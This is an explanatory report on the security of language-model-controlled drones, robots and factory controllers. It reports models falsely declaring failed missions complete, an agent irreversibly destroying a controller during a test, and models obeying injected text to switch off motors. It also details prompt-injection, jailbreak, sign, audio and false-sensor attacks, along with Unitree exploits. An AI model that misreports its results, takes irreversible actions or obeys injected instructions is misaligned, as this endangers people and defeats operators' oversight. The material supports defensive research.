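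Adomavicius's *ardupilot-mcp* has the same two switches but treats a drone as simulated if the connection stays within one computer. The first test is safer, because a relay program on that computer may be passing the commands on to a real drone. However, *ardupilot-mcp* gives the model less to do. It mainly diagnoses why a drone won't arm, and Adomavicius left out takeoff and navigation for now because a drone might fly away. The *MAVProxy MCP module*, an early connector from August 2026, also requires a separate setting for flight commands.

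The connector by deepak61296 protects the drone's safety settings as well. The model cannot change the geofence, the failsafes or the arming checks unless the owner allows it. This restriction covers changes to any value, because a much larger fence protects no better than one that is off. Turning on the flight functions also turns on the autopilot's own fence and makes the drone return home if it loses contact with the connector. Neither deepak61296 nor Adomavicius had yet flown a real drone with their software.

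Ramos-Silva and Burke's DroneServer has had far more testing. In their trials, 21 language models commanded simulated drones and six commanded real ones. The connector had 45 functions in December 2025 and has 98 in version 2.0.2. It rejects commands that contain values outside set ranges, would take the drone beyond its fence, or are sent at the wrong stage of a flight. DroneServer was developed from MAVLinkMCP, an older connector without a fence. In a test mission that called for the drone to leave its permitted zone, it did so in 9 of 30 trials with MAVLinkMCP and in none with DroneServer.

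The models never called 39 of the 98 functions in any scored trial. Ramos-Silva and Burke discuss this mainly as a problem of space, because the descriptions of all 98 take up about 23,000 tokens of a model's prompt. When they gave three small models only 25 functions, only one flew better, but no failure came from a missing function. An owner could therefore probably remove many functions with little loss of performance, and the model would have fewer ways to do something unexpected.

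### An OPC UA connector with no limits of its own

*opcua-mcp* has five functions for browsing a controller's catalogue and reading or writing one or more values. Its setup example gives only the controller's address, with no user name or certificate, so it presumably connects as an anonymous user. A controller that requires a login would reject it. The connector's documentation describes no limits or confirmations, so if a controller accepts anonymous users, the controller's own access rules determine what the model can change.

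The documentation also mistakenly describes the function that writes several values as one that reads a value. If the software gives the model the same description, the model could call the function to read a machine's settings and change them instead.

The table compares the main connectors. A second, unrelated project called *mavlink-mcp*, by the GitHub user hieutachi, also starts in read-only mode.

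| Connector | What the model can do | Limits and confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| *ROS MCP Server* | Use the topics, services, actions and settings that rosbridge exposes | None listed |
| *opcua-mcp* | Browse, read and write values | None listed |
| DroneServer | Fly, run missions, change settings, cut the motors | Fence, value ranges, flight-stage checks, one-time codes |
| *mavlink-mcp* (deepak61296) | Read data; fly once the owner allows it | Second switch for real drones, fence, altitude limit, protected safety settings |
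| *mavlink-mcp* (hieutachi) | Read data; fly once the owner allows it | 200-metre fence, 50-metre altitude limit, confirmation for arming and takeoff |
| *ardupilot-mcp* | Read data; change settings and arm once the owner allows it | Second switch for real drones, no forced arming |

### Who gives the confirmation

MCP lets a developer mark each function as read-only or potentially destructive. A chat program can then run read-only functions automatically and ask the user before running destructive ones. The connector by deepak61296 marks its functions this way, but the chat program and its user decide which functions need approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, asks before running any of the connector's flight functions by default, but the user can turn these prompts off. The connector therefore cannot guarantee that a person has seen a command before it runs.

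The connector by hieutachi has its own confirmation check. A call to arm the drone or take off must include "confirm=true". The function's description includes an instruction to ask a human first and never set the value on its own initiative, but the model still fills in the value. If the model doesn't ask, the call looks the same as one that a person approved. Landing, hovering and returning home need no confirmation, so the model can always make the drone safer without delay.

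In DroneServer, when the model requests a dangerous action, the connector replies with an "are you sure?" message and a one-time code that the model must send back. This stops a single accidental call and prevents an old code from being reused. However, the code goes to the same model that made the request. Ramos-Silva and Burke tested this by putting an outsider's instructions into text that the models read. Some models followed the instructions and sent the code back, which switched the motors off. With its reasoning mode off, Grok 4.20 did this in all ten of its trials.

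The researchers recommend a second step that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator. They have not built one yet.

### The crash in Burke's flight tests

A connector can also cause an accident without any attacker. During flight testing, a function named "pause_mission" made a drone descend from 25 metres and crash, according to Burke's *MAVLink MCP Server*, the public description of the software that became DroneServer. In November 2025 Burke deprecated the function and told users to call "hold_mission_position" instead.

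Burke does not say whether the drone in the warning was real. It was probably simulated, because all the real flights Ramos-Silva and Burke report were in cages, and the cage in their first experiments was only about 3 metres high.

The title of the crash report mentions loiter mode, in which an ArduPilot drone normally holds its position. A thread on ArduPilot's forum, *Mid-Flight LOITER in MAVProxy*, describes a simulated drone that hit the ground after switching to this mode. Another user explains that in loiter mode the drone takes its throttle setting from a radio controller. If nobody has set up a controller, the drone reads the throttle as at its minimum and descends until it lands or crashes. The same thing may have happened in Burke's test, although the warning does not give the cause.

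None of MAVLink's protections would have prevented this crash. The command came from an authorised sender and arrived intact, but the function did something other than its name suggested. A human pilot could have made the same choice, but might have seen the drone descending in time to take over. A model receives the drone's altitude only when it requests the data.

The description of version 1.4.0, from the following month, still lists "pause_mission" among the available functions. Removing the function would be safer than warning people about it, because a model chooses from the functions it is given.

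Other accidents in the tests came from timing errors. Models tended to treat a command as finished as soon as they sent it. When the task was to take off, fly somewhere and land, a model might send all three commands at once, and the drone would land before reaching its destination. One simulated drone hit an obstacle because the model sent it towards its destination before it had climbed high enough.

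Burke changed the connector to prevent this. In version 1.4.0, the takeoff function does not return until the drone has reached its altitude, and the connector blocks a landing far from the destination. Ramos-Silva and Burke had wanted the connector to be a simple interpreter, with the model doing all the monitoring, but they ended up building part of a ground control station into it.

### Failed missions that models reported as successes

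Ramos-Silva and Burke later scored 1,037 trials, including 27 on real drones. The mission failed in 124 trials, and in half of those the model reported success to the operator. One model reported "MISSION COMPLETE" in a message that also gave the drone's position, which was 1,209 metres from its launch point.

The researchers read the transcripts of all 62. In 5 cases, the model had repeated a false status from the connector. In another 23, the connector's message was true but easy to misread, usually because it reported success when the drone had accepted a command but not yet carried it out. In the remaining 34, nothing from the connector supported the claim. Better messages could therefore prevent some false reports, but probably not most. An operator needs to see the mission's status directly from the software that tracks it.

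Models also had trouble timing a wait. One mission required a hover of about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that. The hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making more calls, so the length of the hover depended on how quickly the model responded.

A script without a language model passed all eight routine and safety missions it flew on ArduPilot, with exact timing. The researchers conclude that a script is the better controller for a task planned in advance. A model is more useful when details are missing. In one mission, a model had to look up the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return, and 37 of 51 trials succeeded.

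### A missing minus sign

Errors of this kind also occur with machines other than drones. In *Beyond touch-based HMI*, Hofmann, Kreitlein and colleagues (2025) let five language models operate a Siemens factory controller through OPC UA. The controller's four values were a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. The models had one function to read a value, one to set it and one to adjust it by an amount or a percentage, so they did not need to do the arithmetic.

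Each model received 50 typed commands, each to change one to four values. A command counted as correct only if every value was right afterwards. GPT-5 mini got 49 right, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano got 48 each. Two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, got 45 each. In total, the models got 235 of 250 commands right, or 94%. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

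The errors were simple. The 15 failed commands contained 16 of them, because GPT-5 got the sign wrong and also repeated the call in one command:

| Error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 9 | GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 when asked to reduce it by 10 |
| Repeated call | 3 | Qwen3 raised the speed by 40 instead of 20 |
| Misread verb | 2 | GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 when asked to drop it by 5 |
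| Wrong function | 1 | gpt-oss-20b added 30 to the speed instead of setting it to 30 |
| Question instead of action | 1 | GPT-5 mini asked the operator to confirm its interpretation |

The last row counts as an error because the study measured direct execution, but in a factory, asking a question is often the best response to an unclear command. In the other 14 failures, the model left at least one value wrong.

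An upper limit on the motor speed would catch few of these mistakes, since a speed that is 10 or 20 too high may still be within the permitted range. Most of the errors came from leaving out the minus sign that the adjust function needed for a reduction. Separate "increase" and "decrease" functions would probably have prevented many of them.

Hofmann and colleagues also put the controllers' addresses and any login details into the model's instructions. With the GPT-5 models, this sends the details to OpenAI. A model can also repeat anything in its prompt, so it is safer to store credentials in the connector, where the model cannot read them. The study had no attacker and did not examine this risk.

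### Hidden text and a factory pump

In July 2025 the security researcher veganmosfet tested what an outsider could do through a connector to WinCC, Siemens's software for supervising plants. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* describes how the researcher downloaded an open-source connector that let Claude read and change WinCC's "tags", the named values that represent equipment such as pumps. The connector used a web interface, not OPC UA, and for safety the researcher connected it to a simple imitation of WinCC.

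In the test scenario, an engineer uses the same Claude program for the plant and for everyday office work. The engineer receives an email with a PDF attached and asks Claude to summarise it. A human reader sees only a request for a salary review, but the PDF also contains a hidden instruction for the model to switch on a pump. Claude wrote the summary and, in the same response, called the function that switched on the pump.

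The chat program did not ask the engineer first, because the engineer had already clicked "always accept" for this function after too many similar questions. People who click this button probably have their own future requests in mind, but the approval also covered a request that came from somebody else's document.

According to veganmosfet, the connector had no bug. It carried out the model's commands, and the model could not reliably distinguish the engineer's request from the text of the PDF. The article's account of damaged machines is fictional, and the test changed only a value in the imitation system. The researcher tried one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reports no success rate, so the test shows that the attack could work on a 2025 model but not how often it would work on a current one.

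The researcher recommends read-only access by default, confirmation for every action, and treating emails, PDFs and logs as hostile. Read-only access would have prevented the pump from starting, whatever the PDF contained. Confirmations are less reliable, because the engineer in the story had grown tired of them and turned them off. Requiring them only for changes to the plant, not for readings, would keep them rare enough for people to read. The engineer could also summarise emails in a separate program with no access to the plant.

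### A controller that an agent broke by mistake

In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that an AI agent had permanently disabled an industrial controller during a security test. Forescout's researchers had asked the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, to develop programs for the controller and try them on the real device. The programs became more complex, and the controller failed after one of them wrote to a part of memory connected to its permanent storage.

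The agent destroyed the device even though no outsider had misled it. In Forescout's words, "the AI did what we asked it to do". The researchers believe a debugger, a tool for looking inside a running program, would have made failed programs easier to diagnose. A stronger separation between the controller's software and its hardware could have reduced the damage.

The test was far from normal factory work, so it does not show how often an agent would break a controller in everyday use. It does show that some mistakes are permanent. An operator can quickly correct a wrong motor speed, but restarting this controller did not repair it. Forescout considers an authorised agent that takes the wrong action a more immediate risk than one that decides by itself to attack a controller.

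Forescout's agent also had much more freedom than a model behind a typical connector. Hofmann and colleagues gave their models three functions and four values to change, whereas Forescout's agent had a terminal and could run programs it had just written. Nobody could have listed in advance everything it might do to the controller.

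## Experiments with injected instructions

The test with the factory pump gave no success rate for hidden instructions. Other researchers have measured how often robots obey instructions that their operators never gave. The success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the wording, and most come from simulations.

### Harmful requests from the user

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, tested a simpler case, in which the robot's own user asks for something harmful. It covered three systems: Nvidia's Dolphins, a model that plans a car's driving from short videos; the Clearpath Robotics Jackal, a wheeled robot which used GPT-4o as its planner in this study; and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog sold to the public, which runs on GPT-3.5.

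The team chose seven harmful actions for each system, such as driving into pedestrians or blocking an emergency exit, and made five attempts at each. The table gives the number of successes out of 35.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| PAIR, an automated method for chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Request for the movements alone, without the harmful purpose | 35 | 32 | 34 |
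| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

PAIR uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a third model scores how harmful the answer is. The attacking model then uses the score to write a better request. This often failed against robots because the robot's model wrote an essay about the action or called functions that the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR, the team's method, gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and checks whether the robot could execute the answer. RoboPAIR needed at most ten rounds.

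The third row matters more today than the perfect scores in the last one. After a model refused a request, the researchers asked only for the movements, and it usually complied. The danger of a movement depends on the situation, so a model that judges a request by its wording has no reason to refuse. Better training against trick requests would not solve this, because the request contains no trick and the model would need information about what is in front of the robot.

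The 100% figures also come from older models, of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, with only five attempts per action. Dolphins only wrote driving plans and did not control a car. Robey writes in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that the team told the manufacturers and leading AI companies before publishing.

In these tests, the attacker issues the commands. A warehouse can reduce that risk by controlling who may give the robot orders, but this does little against prompt injection.

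### Text that sends a robot to the wrong zone

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) uses a simulated warehouse task in which a small TurtleBot3 robot running ROS 2 reads the text on an object. A language model decides from this text where the robot should go, and a program converts the decision into a fixed speed command. With ordinary text, the robot always went to zone A. An attack succeeded if text on the object made the robot head for zone B.

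Dorzhiev, of Pennsylvania State University, tested three variants of injected text on five models, running each combination 100 times. One variant was an open instruction to disregard earlier instructions. The other two imitated formatting that models associate with messages from the system they are part of. The models differ greatly in size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

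| Model | Parameters (billions) | Open override | Imitated formatting, first variant | Imitated formatting, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Model size did not predict the results, so a larger model is not necessarily safer. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter one followed the injected instructions every time, while two models in between never followed the open override but did follow both other variants. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught these two to recognise the usual vocabulary of such attacks, but did not test this. The experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training because it included only one model of each size, from several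 developers.

The 61% for DeepSeek needs correcting because Dorzhiev counted about 15 of the 100 runs as failed attacks when the model's answer arrived too late. Among the runs answered in time, the attack succeeded in roughly 72%.

Dorzhiev also uses this figure to argue for larger samples, since five runs had suggested that DeepSeek always followed the injected instruction. Larger samples are useful for DeepSeek but less so for the other models. All the models ran on a setting that makes them answer the same input in nearly the same way each time, so 100 runs mostly repeat one test. Qwen's 0% means that one sentence failed 100 times, and another sentence with the same aim might have worked. Trying 100 different sentences once each would reveal more about a model.

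The camera and microphone parts of the experiment were smaller. A text recognition program read five computer-generated images, one of them blurred, well enough to preserve the instructions. A plan to use a real camera ran into technical problems. For the microphone, Dorzhiev had a computer voice read the three variants aloud and a speech recognition program transcribe them. DeepSeek then followed each of the first two variants in all 30 runs and the third in 29 of 30, with one late answer.

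Transcription destroyed the third variant's formatting and got most of its words wrong by the standard measure. The attack still succeeded more often than it did with the clean text. Enough meaning survived for the attack to work on this model, and a defence that looks only for suspicious formatting would have missed the attack.

### False readings from a range sensor

Dorzhiev's last attack contained no instruction. Many robots carry a laser sensor that measures the distance to objects all around them. In the experiment, a program divided the sensor's readings into eight directions and described each as clear or close. This description went into the part of the prompt that holds the model's standing instructions, and the model decided whether to drive on, turn or stop.

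A second program published false readings on the sensor's topic. The robot turned when they showed an obstacle ahead and stopped when they showed obstacles on every side. It also stopped when they showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in the other seven directions. DeepSeek acted on the false readings in all 90 runs, 30 for each pattern. Dorzhiev tested no other model in this experiment and did not connect the simulator's own sensor, so DeepSeek received only the false readings.

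The robot had ROS 2's security features off. Dorzhiev concedes that anyone able to publish false sensor data on such a robot could also publish speed commands to its motors and "trivially seize control of the robot". An attacker who only wants to move the robot does not need to deceive the model. Turning on SROS2 would keep an outsider off both the sensor topic and the speed-command topic.

The experiment still shows a weakness that direct motor commands could not. The controller did not compare the readings with another sensor or with the situation a moment earlier. A monitor that passes only commands chosen by the model would also have passed the commands based on these false readings. The log would have shown a robot stopping sensibly for an obstacle, and an investigator would have had to discover that the obstacle never existed.

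This weakness may matter more on a robot with SROS2 set up properly than on the unprotected robot in the test. SROS2 would stop a hijacked range sensor program from commanding the wheels, as it would the hijacked camera program described earlier, so false distances would be the main thing the program could still send.

Much of the fault for the 90 successes lies with a controller that gave the model one description of its surroundings and no means of checking it. The paper describes no second source that the model could have consulted. The results do not show that language models are especially easy to deceive, because Dorzhiev did not test a conventional navigation program for comparison, and such a program also stops for an obstacle that its sensor reports.

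### A filter that depended on its word list

Dorzhiev also built a filter for text from the camera and microphone. Its first stage checks for suspicious words and patterns, and blocks any message that names both zones. If a message is suspicious for another reason, a second language model classifies it as malicious or not. The filter does not cover the range sensor's data, which enters the prompt by another route.

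Across the five models, the three text variants succeeded in an average of 83.5% of runs without the filter, but none of these known attacks succeeded with it. Dorzhiev then reworded the attacks in 19 ways and tried each 30 times on Llama-3.3-70B, one of the two models that had followed every injected instruction. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the message passed the filter and changed the robot's destination. Dorzhiev withdrew an earlier figure of 52.6%, which came from a simplified copy of the filter.

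Two of the 19 rewordings produced all 58 successes behind the 10.2% figure. One worked in all 30 trials and the other in 28, so an attacker who found either could use it repeatedly. The 10.2% is therefore not the chance that an attack gets through, and a different choice of 19 rewordings would have given a different percentage.

Three more rewordings also passed the filter, but the model ignored them and went to zone A. The filter therefore missed five of the 19. Dorzhiev warns against relying on the chance that the model will ignore instructions the filter misses.

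The first stage classed all five messages as clean, so none reached the judging model in the second stage. Running that model on every message would have added delay. Dorzhiev proposes a further stage that compares the meaning of a message with that of known attacks, but has not yet built it.

A strict filter can also block legitimate commands. This one let through all 20 ordinary commands in the test, but each named only one zone. In a real warehouse, a dispatcher will often want a robot to take a box from zone A to zone B, and the rule against naming both zones would block that order.

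### Spoken warnings that halt a robot

An attacker may want only to stop a robot from working. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) examined whether short spoken warnings could do this, using phrases that a person might shout in a real emergency. A model that stops in response is doing what its developers want, except that there is no emergency.

The two researchers, at the University of Haifa, simulated the decisions of a household robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, its current task and a transcript of the microphone's audio. It then chose one of 25 functions, such as picking up an object, calling a person or stopping. They tried 15 phrases on four models. They also used seven versions of the robot's standing instructions, one ordinary and six with an added rule against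 false warnings.

The strictest rule required the model to ignore everything it heard except its operator's instructions. The table gives results for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" includes stopping, calling a person and merely acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

| Model | Stopped, ordinary instructions | Stopped, told to ignore audio | Any disruption, told to ignore audio |
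|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% | 30% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 10% | 98% |

The rule worked well on Gemini, but with it in place, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A robot that follows the rule to ignore false warnings from a hidden loudspeaker could therefore also ignore a worker whose hand is caught.

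Qwen rarely stopped under this rule. In 88% of trials it announced that it had heard the warning and would not act on it, which used up the turn it should have worked in. The 98% figure overstates the effect of the attack, because Qwen often gave such empty replies even when nobody had said anything. Steinberg and Gal calculated that the false warnings added about 31.5 percentage points. The broader measure also counts calling a person as disruption, though that may be the best response for a robot that hears of a gas leak.

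Another rule required the models to act only on the operator's registered voice. On average, they still stopped in 58% of trials, compared with 68% under the ordinary instructions, though Qwen stopped more often. A model that reads a transcript cannot verify who spoke, so the check has to happen in the speech recognition software or earlier.

Several warnings were more persuasive than one, but only if they differed. In a separate comparison with ordinary instructions, one phrase stopped the four models in 62% of trials on average. Three different phrases stopped them in 91%, and the same phrase repeated three times in 53%. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. Safety engineers want systems to reason this way about separate sensors, but in these trials every warning came from one attacker through one microphone.

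At least in Qwen, this obedience seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. The researchers tested a version of Qwen with much of its safety training removed, and it stopped about as often as the normal version, 14.5% of the time against 13.8% across the wider set of phrases and rules. The altered model also failed to get on with its task in most trials, even without an attack.

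How the operator gave commands also made a difference. When the operator typed them and the microphone picked up only other people's speech, between 2% and 4% of the phrases stopped the robot. When the operator's commands also came through the microphone, 5% to 14% did. The paper describes the typed setting inconsistently, so this comparison needs repeating, but if the result holds, a separate channel for the operator would be a cheap protection.

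Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that someone close enough to play a false warning could often unplug the robot or stand in its way. Stopping unnecessarily is usually the safest error for a ground robot, and any bystander should be able to make it stop. The attack is more serious where a halt has serious consequences, or if someone tampers with a transcription service that many robots share. The researchers recommend that safety decisions not depend on the language model alone.

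### Signs that a camera can read

The sign experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, include a physical robot. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested two models that interpret images, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, a car had to decide what to do at a crossing, and another drone had to find a particular police car. In each task, a sign in the camera's view was meant to change the model's decision.

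The researchers used a language model to suggest wordings for the signs and a search program to choose the wording and colours. They kept what worked across many pictures, then tested the finished signs on pictures not used in the search. Models sometimes make the wrong choice even when no sign is present, so the table shows the error rates with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
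|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

GPT-4o, the more capable model, was easier to mislead, probably because it reads text better. InternVL's results make the attack look more effective than it was, particularly for driving, where the sign added only 18 percentage points to an already high error rate.

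An improvised sign would probably work less well than those in the study. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with good wording in plain colours succeeded in about 26% of cases, compared with 73% when the search also chose the colours. The team does not know why appearance matters so much, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. The attacker in the study also had advantages a passer-by would lack, including knowing the instructions the robot's software gives its model and being able to query the model beforehand.

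The team then let a drone complete its landing in a flight simulator. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign, even though the camera angle and light kept changing.

For the physical test, the researchers placed a small robot car behind another vehicle in a corridor, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed the signs on paper and photographed the scene with the car's camera from different positions and in different light. GPT-4o's output was to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside it. For InternVL, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. The percentages measure wrong decisions about camera images, and the paper does not report how many led to collisions.

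In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the vehicle in front and noted that moving could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe. It had treated the sign as information about the road, which is what signs normally provide. Teaching models to separate instructions from data would therefore only partly solve this problem, because a model that ignored instructions on signs could still rely on false information from them.

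Burbano and colleagues reject two simple defences for robots in public places. Ignoring all text would leave a car unable to read a road worker's sign. Accepting only authenticated signs requires a fixed group of people who may put them up, and a street has no such group. A warehouse comes closer to having one because its owner decides what hangs on the walls, but parcels still arrive with labels that strangers wrote.

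### Newer models and real controllers

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed instructions on physical objects without knowing what the user had asked the model to do. Success rates reached 98% across ten models, in tests that included planning and navigation.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated teams of household robots that share one model. Text aimed at one robot could also change what its teammates did, because the model received every robot's observations in a single prompt. Giving each robot its own call to the model reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They ran each attack five times with GPT-4o mini, so their percentages are rough.

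None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, which resist prompt injection much better in other settings and may not follow RIPA's injected text as readily as Llama did. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic calls the later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

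But these benchmarks test software agents on hostile text in places such as web pages, and don't include signs, speech or false sensor readings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of models for wearable devices, tested 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on text in their surroundings. It found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model harder to mislead.

Many robots may also never run the strongest models. A robot that must react quickly or work without a network connection needs a model small enough to run on its own computer, and UC Santa Cruz notes that InternVL can do so. The weaker models in these studies could therefore remain in use on robots long after they have been replaced in chatbots. Separate demonstrations have involved some commercial robots, including Unitree's.

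The simple controllers in the experiments probably make some attacks look more dangerous than they would be on a finished product. RIPA's robot turned the model's choice directly into a speed, and Steinberg and Gal simulated only the decision, without a robot. On a robot with Nav2 between the model and the wheels, a misled model could choose a bad destination, but the robot would still steer around obstacles. Avoiding obstacles would help the car in the corridor but not the robot in RIPA's main test, where the route to zone B may be clear. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) cites both studies as grounds for assuming that an attacker may fully control the planning model, in which case a separate plan checker has to catch the wrong destination.

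## Unitree robots and their language model agents

Researchers built most of the controllers in these experiments for the test and kept them simple. The Chinese company Unitree sells robots that come with a language model agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and the robot's software carries them out. Researchers have attacked these robots through ordinary software flaws and through the sounds and images the model receives.

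*Skynet Starter Kit*, by Qu, Xu and Xiao, describes Unitree as one of the highest-volume makers of commercial robots. Its products include the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics says researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The long list of published flaws therefore does not show that Unitree's robots are less secure than competitors', which fewer people may have examined.

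### DDS inside the robots

Programs on these robots exchange messages over DDS. Unitree's development kit uses Cyclone DDS, one of the DDS implementations that ROS 2 supports, and Unitree publishes its message formats for ROS 2. A ROS 2 program can therefore read the robot's sensors and send it commands without a translator. It can use Unitree's motion software to make the robot walk at a set speed or, on models for developers, control the joint motors directly.

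Authentication in DDS is optional on Unitree robots, as it is on other robots. *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, links to an advisory that describes a flaw in the Go2 as missing DDS authentication. An attacker on the same network could install code that ran as root, the account with full control of a computer. The code survived a restart, so it could stay on the robot after the attacker left the network, whereas an attacker who only publishes speed commands loses influence on leaving.

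### Shared keys and missing checks

The table lists five conventional flaws in Unitree's robots. Each could let an attacker run commands on the robot's computer.

| Flaw | Made public | Robots | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (CVE-2025-35027) | September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Secret keys that differ between robots; a check on Wi-Fi settings |
| CVE-2026-27509 | Early 2026 | Go2, Go2 EDU | Authentication on DDS |
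| CVE-2026-76639 | August 2026 | G1 EDU | Authentication on a bridge to DDS; a check on uploaded files |
| CVE-2026-76640 | August 2026 | G1 EDU | Authentication over Bluetooth; a check that a user owns the robot |
| CVE-2026-115995 | October 2026 | Go2 | A check on input that the robot uses in a system command |

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered UniPwn, which IEEE Spectrum believed to be the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid. The flaw is in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Unitree encrypted this connection but built the same keys into its robots. Makris had published those keys in July 2025, so the encryption cannot authenticate whoever connects.

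Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Unitree's robot models share much of their software, so one mistake can affect several of them. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* traces all of the robots' built-in software (firmware) to a single codebase. *Hacking Embodied AI*, an overview by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, adds the R1 humanoid to the affected models.

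The two researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Makris was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. The researchers had tried to warn them before publishing but got no answer.

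### The flaws of August 2026

Olivier Laflamme published the two G1 EDU flaws on 27 August 2026. One was in the service that runs the robot's AI chat. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that this service let users upload "knowledge" for the chatbot but hardly checked the file names. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and states that an attacker on a nearby network needed no login.

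Attackers could exploit this flaw without misleading the language model. It was a familiar mistake in ordinary software, but the robot had that software only because it had a chatbot. A manufacturer that adds a language model also adds upload functions, network connections and stored keys, any of which can introduce flaws.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the other flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, this time over Bluetooth. Unitree's cloud service, which held the means to unlock each robot's secret key, made the problem worse. It checked that whoever asked for a key had a Unitree account, which anyone could open for free, but not that the account owned the robot.

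Unitree responded much better than it had a year earlier. Paganini reports that it added the ownership check within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid a $5,000 reward, and that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. The check blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it, unless the attacker already has the robot's key or an account linked to that robot. However, the check is in the cloud, while other parts of the problem are in the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any firmware version that fixes either flaw.

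Reports differ on which robots are at risk. Paganini writes of any G1 within Bluetooth range, but both INCIBE records list only the G1 EDU, with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that Unitree treats the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other robots. The narrower description is safer to rely on, although the shared codebase gives owners of other models a reason to ask whether their robots are affected. Laflamme also showed that an attack could spread from one robot to another, but the test used only two robots in one room, so it does not show how far an attack would spread through a large fleet.

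Laflamme warned that an intruder could turn off the G1's collision detection or replace its onboard AI models. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so a collision could injure someone. Replacing a model would also discard any training to refuse dangerous requests.

Another Go2 flaw followed on 24 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates its severity as critical, at 9.4, and reports no known exploitation.

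Some owners also worry about Unitree's own access. Recorded Future cites research that found a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. Recorded Future says the robot was transmitting audio and video, but Mayoral-Vilches, who found such transmissions, told IEEE Spectrum only that the data could include sound, images and maps of the surroundings. Either way, the robot does not fit the older threat model.

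### One sentence to the G1's agent

Qu, Xu and Xiao, security researchers at the company DARKNAVY, presented their work in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. They had examined Unitree's radios, network connections, cloud service and language model agent.

The G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions, according to heise's *39C3*, a news report on Qu and colleagues' talk. They used prompt injection to make the agent run commands on the robot's computer. By their account, a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to start an attack that ended in root access. Their summary does not include the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

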